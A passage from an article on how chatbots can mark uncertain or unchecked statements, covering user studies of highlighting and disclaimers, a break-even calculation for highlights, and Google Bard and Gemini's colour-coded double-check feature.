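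The table covers the reasoning questions, and only the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Display | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

With either highlighting or the implied answer, people rejected wrong advice significantly more often. They also seemed to use right advice less often, but neither drop was statistically significant. With highlighting, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after a good decision.

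Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and no display improved it in the bean task. The disclaimer was the same on every reply, so it can't have shown which advice was wrong, and any benefit must have come from more careful reading. Bo and colleagues warn that users may stop noticing such a message over time.

An example with invented acceptance rates shows when highlights are worth using. A chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without highlights, a reader accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. With highlights, the reader accepts 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The reader accepts eight fewer wrong answers but rejects twelve more right ones, so the number of good decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) falls from 76 to 72. If each right answer accepted earns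 one point, highlights raise the reader's score only when each wrong answer accepted loses more than 1.5 points.

| Points lost per wrong answer accepted | Score without highlights | Score with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 |
| 9 | −72 | −12 |

The highlights are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. In the last row they help a great deal, but the reader would do even better by ignoring the chatbot and scoring zero.

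The break-even point also depends on how often the chatbot is right:

break-even harm = (share right × fall in acceptance of right answers) / (share wrong × fall in acceptance of wrong answers)

In Bo and colleagues' reasoning task, highlighting lowered acceptance of right advice by 14 percentage points and of wrong advice by 18. If those changes held elsewhere, highlighting would help users of a chatbot that is right half the time only if accepting wrong advice did more than 0.8 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That threshold would rise to 3.1 times for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and 14.8 times for one that is right 95% of the time. These figures are rough, since the 14-point fall may be partly noise, but they suggest that highlights need to become more precise as chatbots become more accurate, or they will do more harm than good on ordinary questions.

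The scoring treats all right answers as equally valuable, but those in the headache list are not. If the gas leak appears in red because it is unlikely, a user may dismiss it as unreliable. The harm to one user who does so while gas is building up outweighs the benefit of sparing many users a wrong guess about caffeine. A chatbot should therefore use different colours for "this is probably not the cause" and "this statement may be false".

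### Bard's coloured sentences

Google's widely used chatbot Bard could mark individual statements in a reply. In September 2023, it gained a button that compared the reply with web pages line by line, according to Axios' *Google's Bard launches fact-check features as AI race continues* (2023). Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes a test on the history of the band Radiohead. Many sentences turned green, with links to supporting pages. A sentence crediting the band with nine Brit Awards correctly turned brown, since Radiohead had never won one.

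The feature continued in Gemini, with orange in place of brown. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* gives this key:

- Green means that Google Search found content likely to be similar to the statement.
- Orange means that it found content likely to be different, or found nothing relevant.
- No highlight means that there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or that the statement was not meant to be factual.

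Two of the three marks can each mean two things. Orange marks both claims that other pages contradict and claims that no page mentions, though the contradicted ones are much more suspect. A claim that can't be checked looks the same as a greeting. The check also skipped tables, so it would have ignored a table of causes and their probabilities. As with confidence scores for separate sentences, all four bullets in the headache list could turn green.

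Green marks can also mislead readers. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models highlighted the facts in their answers that came from the question. The highlights helped readers with limited time recognise right answers faster and more accurately, but also tended to persuade them that wrong answers were right. A link between a statement and a source shows only that the two resemble each other. Platformer found that users often still had to open the pages to check whether Bard had interpreted them correctly.

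Bard ran the check only when users pressed a button. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product at Google, said that many replies, such as poems and draft emails, don't need checking. Raicu objects in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* that checking is no less important for other questions. Users who see no reason to press the button need the check most. A chatbot could run it automatically for questions about health, law or money, but not for poems.

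### Clutter and detail on demand

Marks on every phrase quickly become tiring. One programmer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study said, "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me." But most of the programmers disliked a single score for the whole program, because it did not help them find the error. Several suggested scoring lines or blocks of code, which resembles the preference for phrases in Do and colleagues' study.

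Designers often try to avoid clutter by showing a simple mark and hiding the details until the reader asks for them. In Villavicencio and colleagues' word display, readers could point at a word to see its exact uncertainty and use a slider to hide shading below a chosen level. The mock-ups in *When Should I Trust This?* included a tick or warning sign with an arrow that opened an explanation inside the chat, and a panel with a note that the rating depended on the quality of the sources. Do and Geyer suggest hiding doubtful text until the reader points at it.

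Almost all the programmers rejected exact probabilities, even when these appeared only on hover, because they had no time to interpret them. They also disliked highlights that updated as they typed. They wanted to control how many highlights appeared and to see the reason for each one, which would help them decide what to change. Do and colleagues recommend letting users turn the marks off, after some participants felt overwhelmed.

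None of these experiments compared the same display with and without its hidden details, so the benefit of including them is still a guess. Many people will never open them. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, just over half of the people who had the option to run a check did not. An explanation of how the system reached a figure can reasonably go in the hidden details, but "check for a leak first" has to be visible from the start.

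### What readers make of unmarked text

When software highlights some passages, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found them sound. Several of the programmers said they took unhighlighted code to be correct. Even good highlights don't justify that assumption, because software can't highlight missing code. One of the programs lacked a line for a special case, and deleting its only highlighted character made it pass every test without fixing that fault. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted the faulty version. The fault was about as common in the other two groups, but those three submitted it sooner. Similarly, if a reply about a headache omitted the leak, highlighting the other three causes couldn't reveal the omission.

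How dangerous it is to assume that unmarked claims are right depends on how well the software estimates uncertainty. Suppose a set of replies makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. Good software might highlight 7 of the wrong claims and 18 of the right ones. That leaves 75 unmarked claims, 3 of them wrong, for an error rate of 4%. Software that highlighted 25 claims at random would, on average, leave 7 or 8 errors among the other 75, which is 10%, the same rate as in the whole set. Both programs highlight 25 claims, so the reader can't tell from the amount of highlighting which one is more reliable.

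Participants in Do and colleagues' study preferred colouring every phrase, which removes the ambiguity, but the answer they saw was only one sentence long. With twenty claims, this would again fill the page with colour. A developer who has tested the marks on claims with known answers could instead state below the reply how often unmarked claims are wrong: "About 1 in 25 of the statements we did not highlight is wrong." A separate line could name anything important that the check did not cover, such as causes missing from the list.
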